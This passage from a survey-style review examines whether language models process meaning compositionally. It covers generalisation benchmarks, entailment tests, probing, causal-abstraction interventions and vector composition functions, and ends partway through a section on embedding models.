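The hardest COGS items put a whole structure in a new grammatical position. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, but the test contains subjects like "the pizza in the oven". Several researchers concluded that transformers are inherently bad at this. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that the problem was the training data. The data contain about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases such as "a cat", and longer ones such as "a cat on a mat".

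Their small transformer got 1.7% of these items right, even with 60% more training sentences of the same kinds. They then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, one after another. Accuracy was 6.2% when phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" appeared only as subjects, and 16.8% when they appeared as objects too. Adjectives raised it to 26.0%, relative clauses to 55.4% and plural nouns to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which add no new kinds of noun phrase, made little difference. Two invented kinds of noun phrase raised accuracy to 92.4%, although the training data still contained no subject like "the pizza in the oven".

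Moisio and colleagues explain that the model has to learn that all these phrases belong to one type and can replace each other. Linguists use similar evidence about replacement to decide which phrases belong together. The original low score therefore reflected the training set at least as much as it reflected transformers. The high score suggests that the network came to treat the phrases alike, but it doesn't show how the network does this.

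Larger pretrained models still fail some of these tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the datasets' training examples. Both models scored 81–84% on COGS. On SCAN commands that need longer action sequences than those in training, they scored 12–18% after ordinary training and 18–23% after reinforcement learning that also rewarded correct outputs. The two kinds of training gave similar results when the models could make several attempts, so the reinforcement learning had mainly changed which answer came first.

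These are small models from 2024, and the tests are poorly suited to the strongest current models. SCAN and COGS require control over what a network has seen in training. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen similar material, perhaps even the test sentences, so a high score might reflect memorization.

Recent work on composition often uses long tasks instead. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) describe current models as still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They place a model inside a program that keeps a long text outside the model's input and lets the model write code and send short pieces to further model calls. After training on short tasks, this system handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model on its own improved less. Because the system breaks the problem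 into parts in text and code, its success is not evidence that the hidden states of a single model call have a compositional structure.

### Entailment questions about adjectives and nouns

Entailment is closer to what semanticists set out to explain. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, asked models questions about adjectives and nouns, then examined the hidden states of the same models. They used three tasks:

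- **AddOne** asks whether a sentence still follows when one removes an adjective. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't entail "The thief was arrested".
- **PLANE** asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- **CompComb** asks which of two expressions is closer in meaning to a noun. For "coat", the right choice is "trenchcoat" and the wrong one is "turncoat", which means a traitor. The researchers wrote its 45 items themselves.

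They tested four model families, each with a base model, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and a larger model. For AddOne and PLANE, they averaged the scores from letting the model write an answer and from comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. These scores are weighted F1, which combines how accurately and how completely a model identifies the items with each answer. CompComb scores are percentages of correct choices, averaged over three prompts.

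| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| Llama-2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| Llama-2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
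| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that neither instruction tuning nor greater model size reliably improves performance. On AddOne, Llama-2 7B's score falls from 77.97 to 18.01 after instruction tuning.

The repeated numbers in the table suggest that some models' answers barely depended on the questions. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, a model that always gives the same answer gets a weighted F1 of 33.33, which is what five models scored on PLANE. Three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne. A model would get that score by always giving the same answer if that answer were correct for about 85% of the items, and it would score about 4 by always giving the opposite answer.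 Llama-2 7B may have switched from nearly always giving the common answer to mostly giving the rare one. If so, we can learn little from the drop about how well it could work out entailments before or after the tuning.

For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states at every fifth layer to predict the correct answer. For CompComb, they checked without a probe whether the vector for "coat" was closer to the vector for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". The results were above chance in every family, and the probes usually did best in the middle layers. They infer that the models reliably encode compositional information but that their answers don't reliably reflect it.

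That reading is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the task, while prompting involves no training. The baseline is random guessing, and if one answer is more common in the test, a probe can beat that baseline by learning which one. A probe could also learn that the answer for "alleged" is usually "no", even if the model never combined "alleged" with "thief". The vectors for "trenchcoat" and "coat" may be close simply because the words occur in similar contexts.

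The paper makes no causal claim and recommends interventions to test whether the models use this information. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the general difficulty with prompting remains. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning greatly changed a model's outputs. A wrong answer may come from how the researcher worded the question, so it doesn't establish that the model lacks the relevant information.

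### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Even a perfect score would not show how a model produces its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies could be as good as an intelligent person's, even though it only looks them up. Dhar and colleagues cite Block's paper for the idea that a non-compositional language model is at least conceivable.

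Nobody could build such a machine for ordinary language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and even the tiny fraction that make sense would be far too many to store. A model that handles new sentences well must therefore use regularities in the language, though these may not be the ones in a semanticist's derivation.

For example, one program could answer AddOne questions by checking a list of adjectives such as "alleged", "fake" and "former", answering "no" if the adjective is on the list and "yes" otherwise. Another could apply the function for "alleged" to the meaning of "thief" and check whether everything in the result must be a thief. Both would give the right answers about the runner and the thief, but the first never computes a meaning for "alleged thief".

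More questions can distinguish these two programs. "The dog did not chase a grey cat" doesn't entail "The dog did not chase a cat", but the list program answers "yes" because "grey" isn't on its list. Someone could then add a rule for "not", and more rules for later failures. Each new test rules out some alternatives, but any finite set of tests leaves others. A model's mistakes also fit more than one explanation, even when it fails a two-step question but can answer each step separately.

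The two programs differ in whether they form a result for "alleged thief" and use it to reach the answer. One can check this in a program by reading the code, but in a network one first has to specify which hidden states would count as that result and what would count as using it.

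## What it takes for a network to implement a linguistic analysis

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. A linguist's analysis of this sentence contains one intermediate result, the subject's number (singular or plural). The subject noun determines this number, which then determines the verb's form.

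The claim that a language model works with subject number can mean three things. The weakest version, about information, is that a researcher can read the subject's number from the model's hidden states. A stronger version, about use, is that the model relies on that information when it chooses the verb form. The strongest, about implementation, is that the model's computation has the same causal structure as the linguistic analysis, so that the subject noun determines some part of the hidden states and that part determines the verb form.

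A model could use the subject's number without implementing the analysis, for example by combining it with other cues such as the number of the nearest noun.

### What a successful probe shows

Probes provide evidence about what information hidden states contain, but that evidence needs careful interpretation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asks whether an accurate probe reveals linguistic structure in the hidden states or has just learned the task from its training labels. For example, a part-of-speech probe could learn to recognise the vector for "dog" in any sentence and memorise that "dog" is usually a noun.

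They measured this with control tasks. In the one for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary receives one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these labels, since the researchers invented them afterwards, so a probe can only succeed by identifying words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018:

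| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is as accurate as the others on the real tags, but it is almost as accurate on meaningless ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network on top of the same word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3%.

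Control tasks can miss some of the shortcuts a probe might use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. The best possible probe for such a task simply memorises each word's tag, so the control measures memorisation and may miss other shortcuts. Researchers therefore have to design the control around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control,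 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the hidden states encode the property. But the property could be encoded without affecting the output under study. A model might encode the subject's number at "cabinet" to help it choose later between "it" and "they", and use other information to choose the verb.

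### From information to use

To support a claim that a network uses information in its hidden states, a researcher has to change those states. The effect must also be specific, because almost any large change to a network will affect its output. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tests models for internal features that detect ungrammatical sentences, and states in advance which results would be evidence against such features. Switching the features off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, and by more than switching off random features does. It should have little or no effect on the probability of grammatical sentences, and clearly less than on ungrammatical ones.

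Across 13 grammatical phenomena, the features usually passed the comparison with random features. But switching them off usually changed the probabilities of grammatical sentences too, often by a similar amount. The models evidently used these features, but probably not to detect violations. If the experiment had included only ungrammatical sentences, the results would have suggested that the features did detect violations.

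### Swapping the number of a subject

To claim that a network implements a linguistic analysis, we need to define "the same causal structure". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a list of possible values and a function that computes its value from other variables. The analysis of agreement becomes a causal model with the words as input, one intermediate variable for the subject's number, and the verb form as output. A neural network is also a causal model, with far more variables.

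The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Let *L* be the network and *H* the linguistic model. Let *i* be an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) the matching intervention on the linguistic model, and τ a translation from states of the network into values of the linguistic variables. The requirement is that

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

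for every intervention under consideration. In other words, we can intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the linguistic model, and get the same answer.

In practice, researchers mostly transplant all or part of a hidden state from one run into another, as in the earlier example with "every dog" and "no dog". They call this an interchange intervention. For subject number, one such test goes as follows:

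1. Run the language model on "The keys to the cabinet", the base sentence. It should predict "are".
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet", the source sentence, and save the hidden state at "cabinet" after some middle layer.
3. Run the base sentence again. At the same position and layer, replace the part of the hidden state thought to hold the subject's number with the same part of the saved state, and keep the rest.
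4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now predicts "is".

The matching intervention on the linguistic analysis sets the number variable to singular but keeps the input "The keys to the cabinet", so the analysis predicts "is". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of sentences, after which the network's output matches the analysis's prediction.

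A swap can fail even if the chosen part contains the grammatical number. Later layers can still attend to the position of "keys", which the researcher has not changed, and might recover the plural from there.

Some swaps, however, succeed whether or not the network represents number separately. Swapping the entire hidden state at the final position after the last layer always produces the source sentence's output, because the next-token scores depend on nothing else. To test whether number is represented separately, we need base and source sentences that also differ in other ways. If the base is "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet" and the source is "Today the key to the cabinet", swapping number alone should produce "was", while swapping the entire state would produce "is". The test also needs sentences like "The moon behind the clouds", in which the noun nearest the verb differs in number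 from the subject.

Scores below 100% are hard to interpret. Geiger and colleagues point out that if a network makes a few errors, we can always write a more complicated algorithm that includes those errors and matches the network better. But the simpler algorithm may explain more. For example, suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the part of its hidden state that normally holds the subject's number is set to plural, we can say the model made the mistake because it misrepresented the number.

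### Analyses with several intermediate results

Agreement needs only one intermediate variable, while a semantic derivation has one for each constituent. The best-studied example with a similar structure is the hierarchical equality task, which comes from psychology. Participants see two pairs of objects and say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results.

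Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network in which one can see the result for each pair directly. Two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the objects in the first pair. The neurons have equal values only if the objects match, so together they represent the result for that pair. Two other neurons do the same for the second pair.

Networks that learn the task from examples are organized less neatly. In one such network, researchers found no group of neurons that matched either intermediate result, but they found matches after rotating the space of hidden states. For example, if a network stores number along a diagonal between two neurons' axes, neither neuron alone holds the number, but one coordinate does after we rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

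Such a rotation is one kind of alignment map. An alignment map φ turns a hidden state into a new list of numbers that can be converted back exactly. The researcher assigns some of these numbers to each variable of the linguistic model, makes the swap there, and applies the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary hidden state. Distributed alignment search, the most common method, automatically adjusts φ so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect.

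The choice of map can decide whether a network counts as processing its input compositionally. Geiger and colleagues consider a circuit that compares the objects in the first pair, then computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. No part of it compares the objects in the second pair. But the result of that comparison can be worked out from the first result and the final answer. It equals the first result if the answer is yes and is the opposite if the answer is no. A map can define the missing variable this way, and the circuit then implements the algorithm with two intermediate results, one for each pair. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether we would want to say that it does. If we do, we can no longer tell compositional processing from direct processing in this case. They conclude that a system implements a computation only relative to a class of permitted maps.

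### When any analysis fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if every alignment map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden states at each layer identify the input and that some hidden state at each layer leads to each possible output. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that the first assumption holds for transformers.

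Their experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not solve the task, which was indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should be completed with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. If the giver is the second, as here, the algorithm returns the first name, and otherwise it returns the second. Suppose the source sentence is about Ann and Tom, and Ann is the giver. Swapping the variable's value from that sentence into the one about Juana and Kristi should then produce "Kristi", which is not the right answer to either sentence.

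Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. Alignment also succeeded, though less accurately, for the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, neither of which can do the task.

If we report that the model implements the algorithm, we are probably describing a computation in the alignment map. The hidden state of an untrained model still identifies the whole sentence, so a powerful map can extract the names, determine who is giving, and construct a vector that the random layers above will turn into the required name.

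This makes claims of implementation empty unless the map is constrained, much as the freedom to choose meanings made bare compositionality empty. If a good map exists for every rival analysis, and for untrained networks as well as trained ones, finding such a map gives us no reason to prefer any of the analyses. The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, but the theorem doesn't depend on size.

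### Linear maps, new data and limits on complexity

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer them. Their evidence for doing so was suggestive. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's own ability to do the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training, while an 8-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Even linear maps, however, sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Networks may also encode some properties non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store its position in the input. As of 2025, they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

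Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that handles English agreement correctly and has one added neuron. The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but no other part of the model uses it. A rotation can still make gender appear to control the verb.

Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and +3 for "The woman next to the counter", while the direction that controls the verb has the value −1 for both because both subjects are singular. A 45-degree rotation replaces these two coordinates, gender and number, with their sum and their difference (gender minus number), up to a constant factor. The sum is −4 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the difference for "man" is −2. If we replace only the sum for "man" with the sum for "woman", the difference stays at −2, so gender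 becomes 0, number becomes 2, and the verb changes to "are". The swap has moved information about gender into the direction for number, which the original model never does.

The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They also found such features in pretrained models, in experiments on agreement and two-digit addition that used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful description of a network must predict the effects of interventions, but that a description can predict them without being faithful.

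This false feature is easy to recognise because English verbs don't agree with the subject's gender. The same error would be much harder to notice for a rule that English does have. For example, a map might read the subject's number from an idle direction and write it into the direction that controls the verb. The map would be highly accurate, but we would be wrong about where the model stores the subject's number.

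Testing the map on new data rules out some bad maps. For the names task, the 100% scores came from new sentences with familiar names. Accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. For subject number, one could fit the map on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and test it on different nouns in a different construction, such as "The dogs that the man saw". This should rule out maps that work only for the words they were fitted on. It probably wouldn't rule out a parasite feature, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns is likely to work for new nouns too.

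One could also limit the complexity of the map. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the debate about probes, which researchers never settled, and note that others have already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. A simple version would repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network and measure the remaining accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't make any vector longer, which prevents a map from amplifying a faint trace of a property. But rotations don't lengthen vectors either, so this limit wouldn't have excluded the false gender feature.

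None of these limits is enough alone. If a simple map scored high on new words and new constructions, and much lower for an untrained network, that would be good evidence for the analysis. Experiments on syntax and entailment meet this standard to varying degrees.

### Can linguistic theory supply the constraints?

In the position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris (2025) propose that linguistics should limit which maps researchers consider. They object that researchers search through nearly unconstrained maps, which makes results hard to reproduce and often impossible to refute. They would allow only maps to "subspaces consistent with descriptive linguistic rules", treat each rule as a hypothesis about the causes of a model's behaviour, and test whether the proposed feature is necessary and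 sufficient. They also want to measure how localised a feature is.

Their examples come from Turkish phonology. One is nasal assimilation, in which *n* becomes *ŋ* (the sound at the end of "sing") before *g*. So /sen+ge/ becomes [seŋge], while /sen+de/ remains [sende]. If a model has a feature for this rule, switching it off should give [senge] for the first form, and forcing it on should give [seŋde] for the second. These are good predictions because each specifies an error that the model would be unlikely to make by accident.

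The other example is vowel harmony. The vowel in many Turkish suffixes matches the last vowel of the stem, so both are pronounced at the front of the mouth or both at the back. "In the book" is *kitapta*, with *a* in the suffix, while "in the house" is *evde*, with *e*. Salhan and Voudouris start from /kitap+da/, which becomes [kitapta], and predict that neither switching the harmony feature off nor forcing it on will change the output. But they say a specific internal variable should change if the model encodes harmony.

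This example is weaker because the suffix in /kitap+da/ already has the right vowel, and the change from *d* to *t* belongs to a separate consonant rule. A model with no harmony feature would also show no change in its output, so the evidence would have to come from the internal variable, and finding that variable requires an alignment map. An input such as /kitap+de/ would be a better test, because a working harmony rule should correct the vowel and switching the rule off should leave [kitapte].

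More generally, linguistics can limit which hypotheses we test without limiting how we map them onto a network. It can specify that subject number is a variable with two values, which words determine it, and which verb forms depend on it, but not whether a network stores number along a line, on a curve or across several layers. Sutter and colleagues chose their algorithm for the names task in advance, and a flexible map still aligned it perfectly with random networks. Such a map would presumably also align a well-motivated rule of Turkish with random networks.

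Linguistic theory can still constrain the map indirectly, by specifying which cases the same map should cover. If harmony is one rule, a single map should work for every suffix that follows it. If subject number is one variable, the map that changes "are" to "is" should also change "themselves" to "itself". A researcher can fit the map on some of the cases the theory groups together and test it on the others.

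The theory can also supply rival hypotheses. *What representations do RNNs learn and use from morpho-phonological processes?* (Li, Rawlins and Smolensky) gives made-up words in which the suffix is *-mi* after *piki* and *gæmæ*, but *-mu* after *tudu* and *dapa*. A learner might store a separate rule for each vowel, or learn one rule under which the suffix copies the frontness or backness of the stem. Interventions could help decide between these hypotheses. If a network has the general rule, a map fitted on stems with *i* and *u* should also work on stems with *æ* and *a*. There is no reason to expect this if the network has separate rules.

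But a network may follow a rule without having the structure that linguists posit for it. Phonologists often explain vowel harmony with a tier, a separate level of representation that contains only the vowels, so that vowels separated by a consonant count as neighbours. *CNNs that robustly compute vowel harmony do not explicitly represent phonological tiers* (Li and Zhou, 2025) reports this result for convolutional networks trained on a toy version of harmony. These are not language models, and the task is very simple. But if we allowed only maps from a network's internal states to a tier, we would either miss how such a network works or, with a flexible enough map, find a tier that isn't there. So the experiment should be able to reject the linguistic analysis.

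### Explanations that are compositional

Some interpretability research applies the word "compositional" to explanations of networks rather than to linguistic meaning. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites the principle usually attributed to Frege, but in its framework the parts are components such as layers and attention heads, combined by the wiring between them. An explanation is compositional if it describes each component and the descriptions, combined according to the wiring, account for the behaviour of the whole network.

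They write the main condition as *I*_S = *I*_C ∘ ⟦·⟧, where ⟦·⟧ maps a component to the function it computes, *I*_C explains that function, and *I*_S explains the component directly from its place in the wiring diagram. The two explanations must agree, which excludes labels that merely sound right for a component and accounts of the model's behavior that leave out how it produces that behavior.

A network can satisfy this without assigning compositional meanings to phrases. Block's imaginary machine has one component that searches its stored conversations for a match and another that prints the next line. We can explain everything the machine does by describing these two components, without mentioning a meaning for "every dog" or any other phrase.

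Gauderis and colleagues notice that their condition is also too easy to meet, since describing every component as "a mathematical function" would satisfy it. They therefore require that someone who has only the explanation be able to reconstruct what each component does, to within a chosen margin of error. Among the explanations that pass this test, they prefer the shortest.

One could judge alignment maps the same way, by counting the length of the map as part of the explanation. For an untrained Pythia model, the map would have to contain a full solution to the names task, so the explanation that the model implements the algorithm would be no shorter than a solution that didn't use the model. For a trained model with a linear map, most of the solution would be in the network.

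## Whether the vector of a phrase can be computed from the vectors of its words

For almost any transformer, some composition function computes the vectors of phrases from the vectors of their words, so the useful question is whether a simple function, chosen in advance, can predict the vectors of new phrases. Researchers in distributional semantics proposed several such functions before transformers existed.

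### Adding and multiplying

Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared functions that add word vectors with functions that multiply them. Let **u** be the vector of the first word and **v** the vector of the second. Simple addition gives **u** + **v**. Weighted addition gives α**u** + β**v**, so one word can count for more than the other. The elementwise product multiplies each component of **u** by the corresponding component of **v**.

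Suppose "law" has the vector (3, 1) and "school" has (1, 2). Addition gives (4, 3) for "law school", and elementwise multiplication gives (3, 2). Each gives the same result for "school law". Weighted addition with α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 gives (1.8, 1.6) for "law school" and (2.2, 1.4) for "school law", so it distinguishes the two phrases.

Mitchell and Lapata found that multiplying word vectors matched human judgments of sentence similarity better than adding them did. This makes sense if each component of a vector counts how often the word occurs near a particular context word. A component of the product is then large only if both words often occur near that context word, which roughly corresponds to the overlap between the set of grey things and the set of dogs.

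Another method in this line of work is dilation, which stretches one vector in the direction of the other. For example, it multiplies the part of the "dog" vector that points toward "grey" by a factor λ and leaves the rest unchanged, apart from rescaling the whole vector.

### Words that act on other words

When word vectors are added, an adjective, whether "fake" or "grey", moves every noun's vector by the same amount in the same direction. Semanticists instead treat "fake" as a function on noun meanings. In 2010 Baroni and Zamparelli proposed a vector version of this idea, in which a noun is still a vector but each adjective is a matrix. Multiplying the noun's vector by the adjective's matrix gives the vector of the phrase.

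For example, suppose the first component of a noun's vector records what a thing looks like and the second records how well it works. A matrix for "fake" could keep the first and reverse the sign of the second, turning (5, 4) for "gun" into (5, −4). It would change a noun with a small second component much less, whereas adding a single vector for "fake" would change every noun by the same amount.

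In the same year, Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, proposed a related approach for whole sentences. The grammatical type of a word determines what kind of object represents it. A transitive verb needs a subject and an object, so it becomes a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers *V*. With subject vector **s** and object vector **o**, component *k* of the sentence vector is

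Σᵢⱼ Vᵢₖⱼ sᵢ oⱼ.

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" now get different vectors because the nouns enter the tensor in different places.

| Function | Formula | Does order or role matter? | Numbers to learn, for vectors of length 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | **u** + **v** | no | none |
| Weighted addition | α**u** + β**v** | yes, if α ≠ β | 2 |
| Elementwise product | uᵢvᵢ | no | none |
| Dilation | (**u**·**u**)**v** + (λ − 1)(**u**·**v**)**u** | yes | 1 |
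| Adjective as matrix | A**v** | yes | 90,000 per adjective |
| Transitive verb as tensor | Σᵢⱼ Vᵢₖⱼ sᵢ oⱼ | yes | 27 million per verb |

The last two rows closely resemble a semantic derivation, with multiplication in place of Function Application. Researchers call the family of grammar-based models DisCoCat. According to *Talking Space* (2021), a DisCoCat model built from sets and relations yields a fragment of Montague semantics. Most DisCoCat models use other kinds of meanings, however, and lack Montague's connection to truth. They combine vectors according to the grammar, but the resulting sentence vector need not encode whether the sentence is true.

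DisCoCirc, a later framework from the same line of research, applies the idea to whole texts. It represents each person or thing as a wire, and each sentence as a process that changes the wires it mentions. In "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", both sentences act on Alice's wire, so the second process starts from the result of the first. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) distinguishes a model whose internal structure follows the grammar from one that only behaves as if it did. A DisCoCirc model has this structure by design, but to show that a transformer has it, someone would have to find it inside the model.

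Duneau tested two versions of DisCoCirc, one built from small neural networks and the other from quantum circuits, on simple questions about short stories. Their scores were within 5% of each other on tests of longer texts and synonyms, but differed by at least 10% on new combinations of familiar parts. The neural version also tended to overfit its training data more. The grammar determines how the components connect, but each component still has to learn something that works in new combinations.

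### Phrases made of the same words

A transformer has no designated vector for a phrase, so researchers have to choose one. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) tried several choices at every layer of five models, including BERT, an early transformer in which each position can attend to words on both sides. They used the vector at the phrase's last word, the average of the vectors across the phrase, the average across the whole input, and the vectors at special tokens that mark the start or end of a text.

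They compared pairs of phrases by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and then compared the cosines with people's ratings of how similar the phrases were. On the full set of 3,345 pairs, the averages agreed with the ratings fairly well. But similar phrases often share words, and even a method that only compared lists of words would score "average person" and "person average" as similar.

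To remove this cue, Yu and Ettinger selected the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same two words in opposite orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812, but that of "law school" and "school law" at 0.382. Simple addition can't predict this difference, because it gives every such pair a cosine of 1. The transformers did little better. Their correlation with human ratings often fell to about zero, and putting the phrases into sentences raised it to less than 0.3 at best.

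Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it could miss a composed meaning that occupies only a small part of them. Yu and Ettinger's second experiment partly addresses this by training a small neural network to recognise paraphrases from the phrase vectors, using pairs that always shared half their words. "Communication infrastructure", for example, is a paraphrase of "telecommunications infrastructure" but not of "data infrastructure". The classifier could have picked out a useful part of the vector, but its accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and about 60% at best when the phrases appeared in sentences.

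The models did well on one older test of composition, in which "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" and "color ran" closer to "dissolve". This shows that the noun can affect how a model represents "ran". But the test had only 16 pairings of a phrase with a comparison word, and associations between single words, such as "horse" and "gallop", might be enough to pass it.

These were small models from 2018 and 2019, so we can't infer from their low scores how well current models represent phrases. But the drop from the full set to the controlled one shows how much apparent success at composition can come from the words alone.

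### Fitting a function to phrase vectors

Yu and Ettinger asked whether phrase vectors reflect human judgments. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, asked more directly whether one can compute a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. They collected 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts annotated with syntax trees, and divided each phrase in two according to its tree. They ran each phrase and its two parts separately through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2.

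Of the functions they tried, an affine map usually predicted the phrase vector best. This is weighted addition plus a constant vector **β**. For one kind of BERT vector, the approximation was

r("green eggs and ham") ≈ 12 r("green eggs") + 20 r("and ham") + **β**.

The right-hand part also tended to contribute more in the other models. Liu and Neubig dropped elementwise multiplication at the start because it was such a poor approximation.

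Most of the raw cosines were very high, but they were hard to interpret because these models' vectors lie in a narrow cone. Even unrelated phrases have similar vectors, so a prediction can score well by pointing near the middle of the cone. Liu and Neubig therefore divided the average distance between the predicted and the correct vector by the average distance between the prediction and the vector of a random phrase. The affine map still performed best in most cases.

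If the fit measured how compositional a phrase is, it should be worse for phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. Liu and Neubig asked three people to rate 1,001 phrases, including many idioms, on how compositional they were. Across the four models and two ways of extracting vectors, the highest correlation between fit and ratings was 0.19, and five of the eight were between −0.05 and 0.02.

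They also selected phrases in which people thought one part contributed more to the meaning than the other, and checked which part's vector was closer to the phrase's vector. The results matched people's judgments 44% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For example, people judged "noble gas" to be closer to "gas", but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to its vector for "noble".

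The one result in the expected direction was that the affine map fitted names of people, places and organisations less well than other phrases in nearly every case. Overall, though, the phrase vectors were predictable for some reason that had little to do with whether the phrases' meanings could be predicted from their words.

### Why a high cosine can mislead

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on newer text-embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. These models return one vector for a whole piece of text, and developers mostly use them for search. The test used 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore", "toothache" and "dumbbell".

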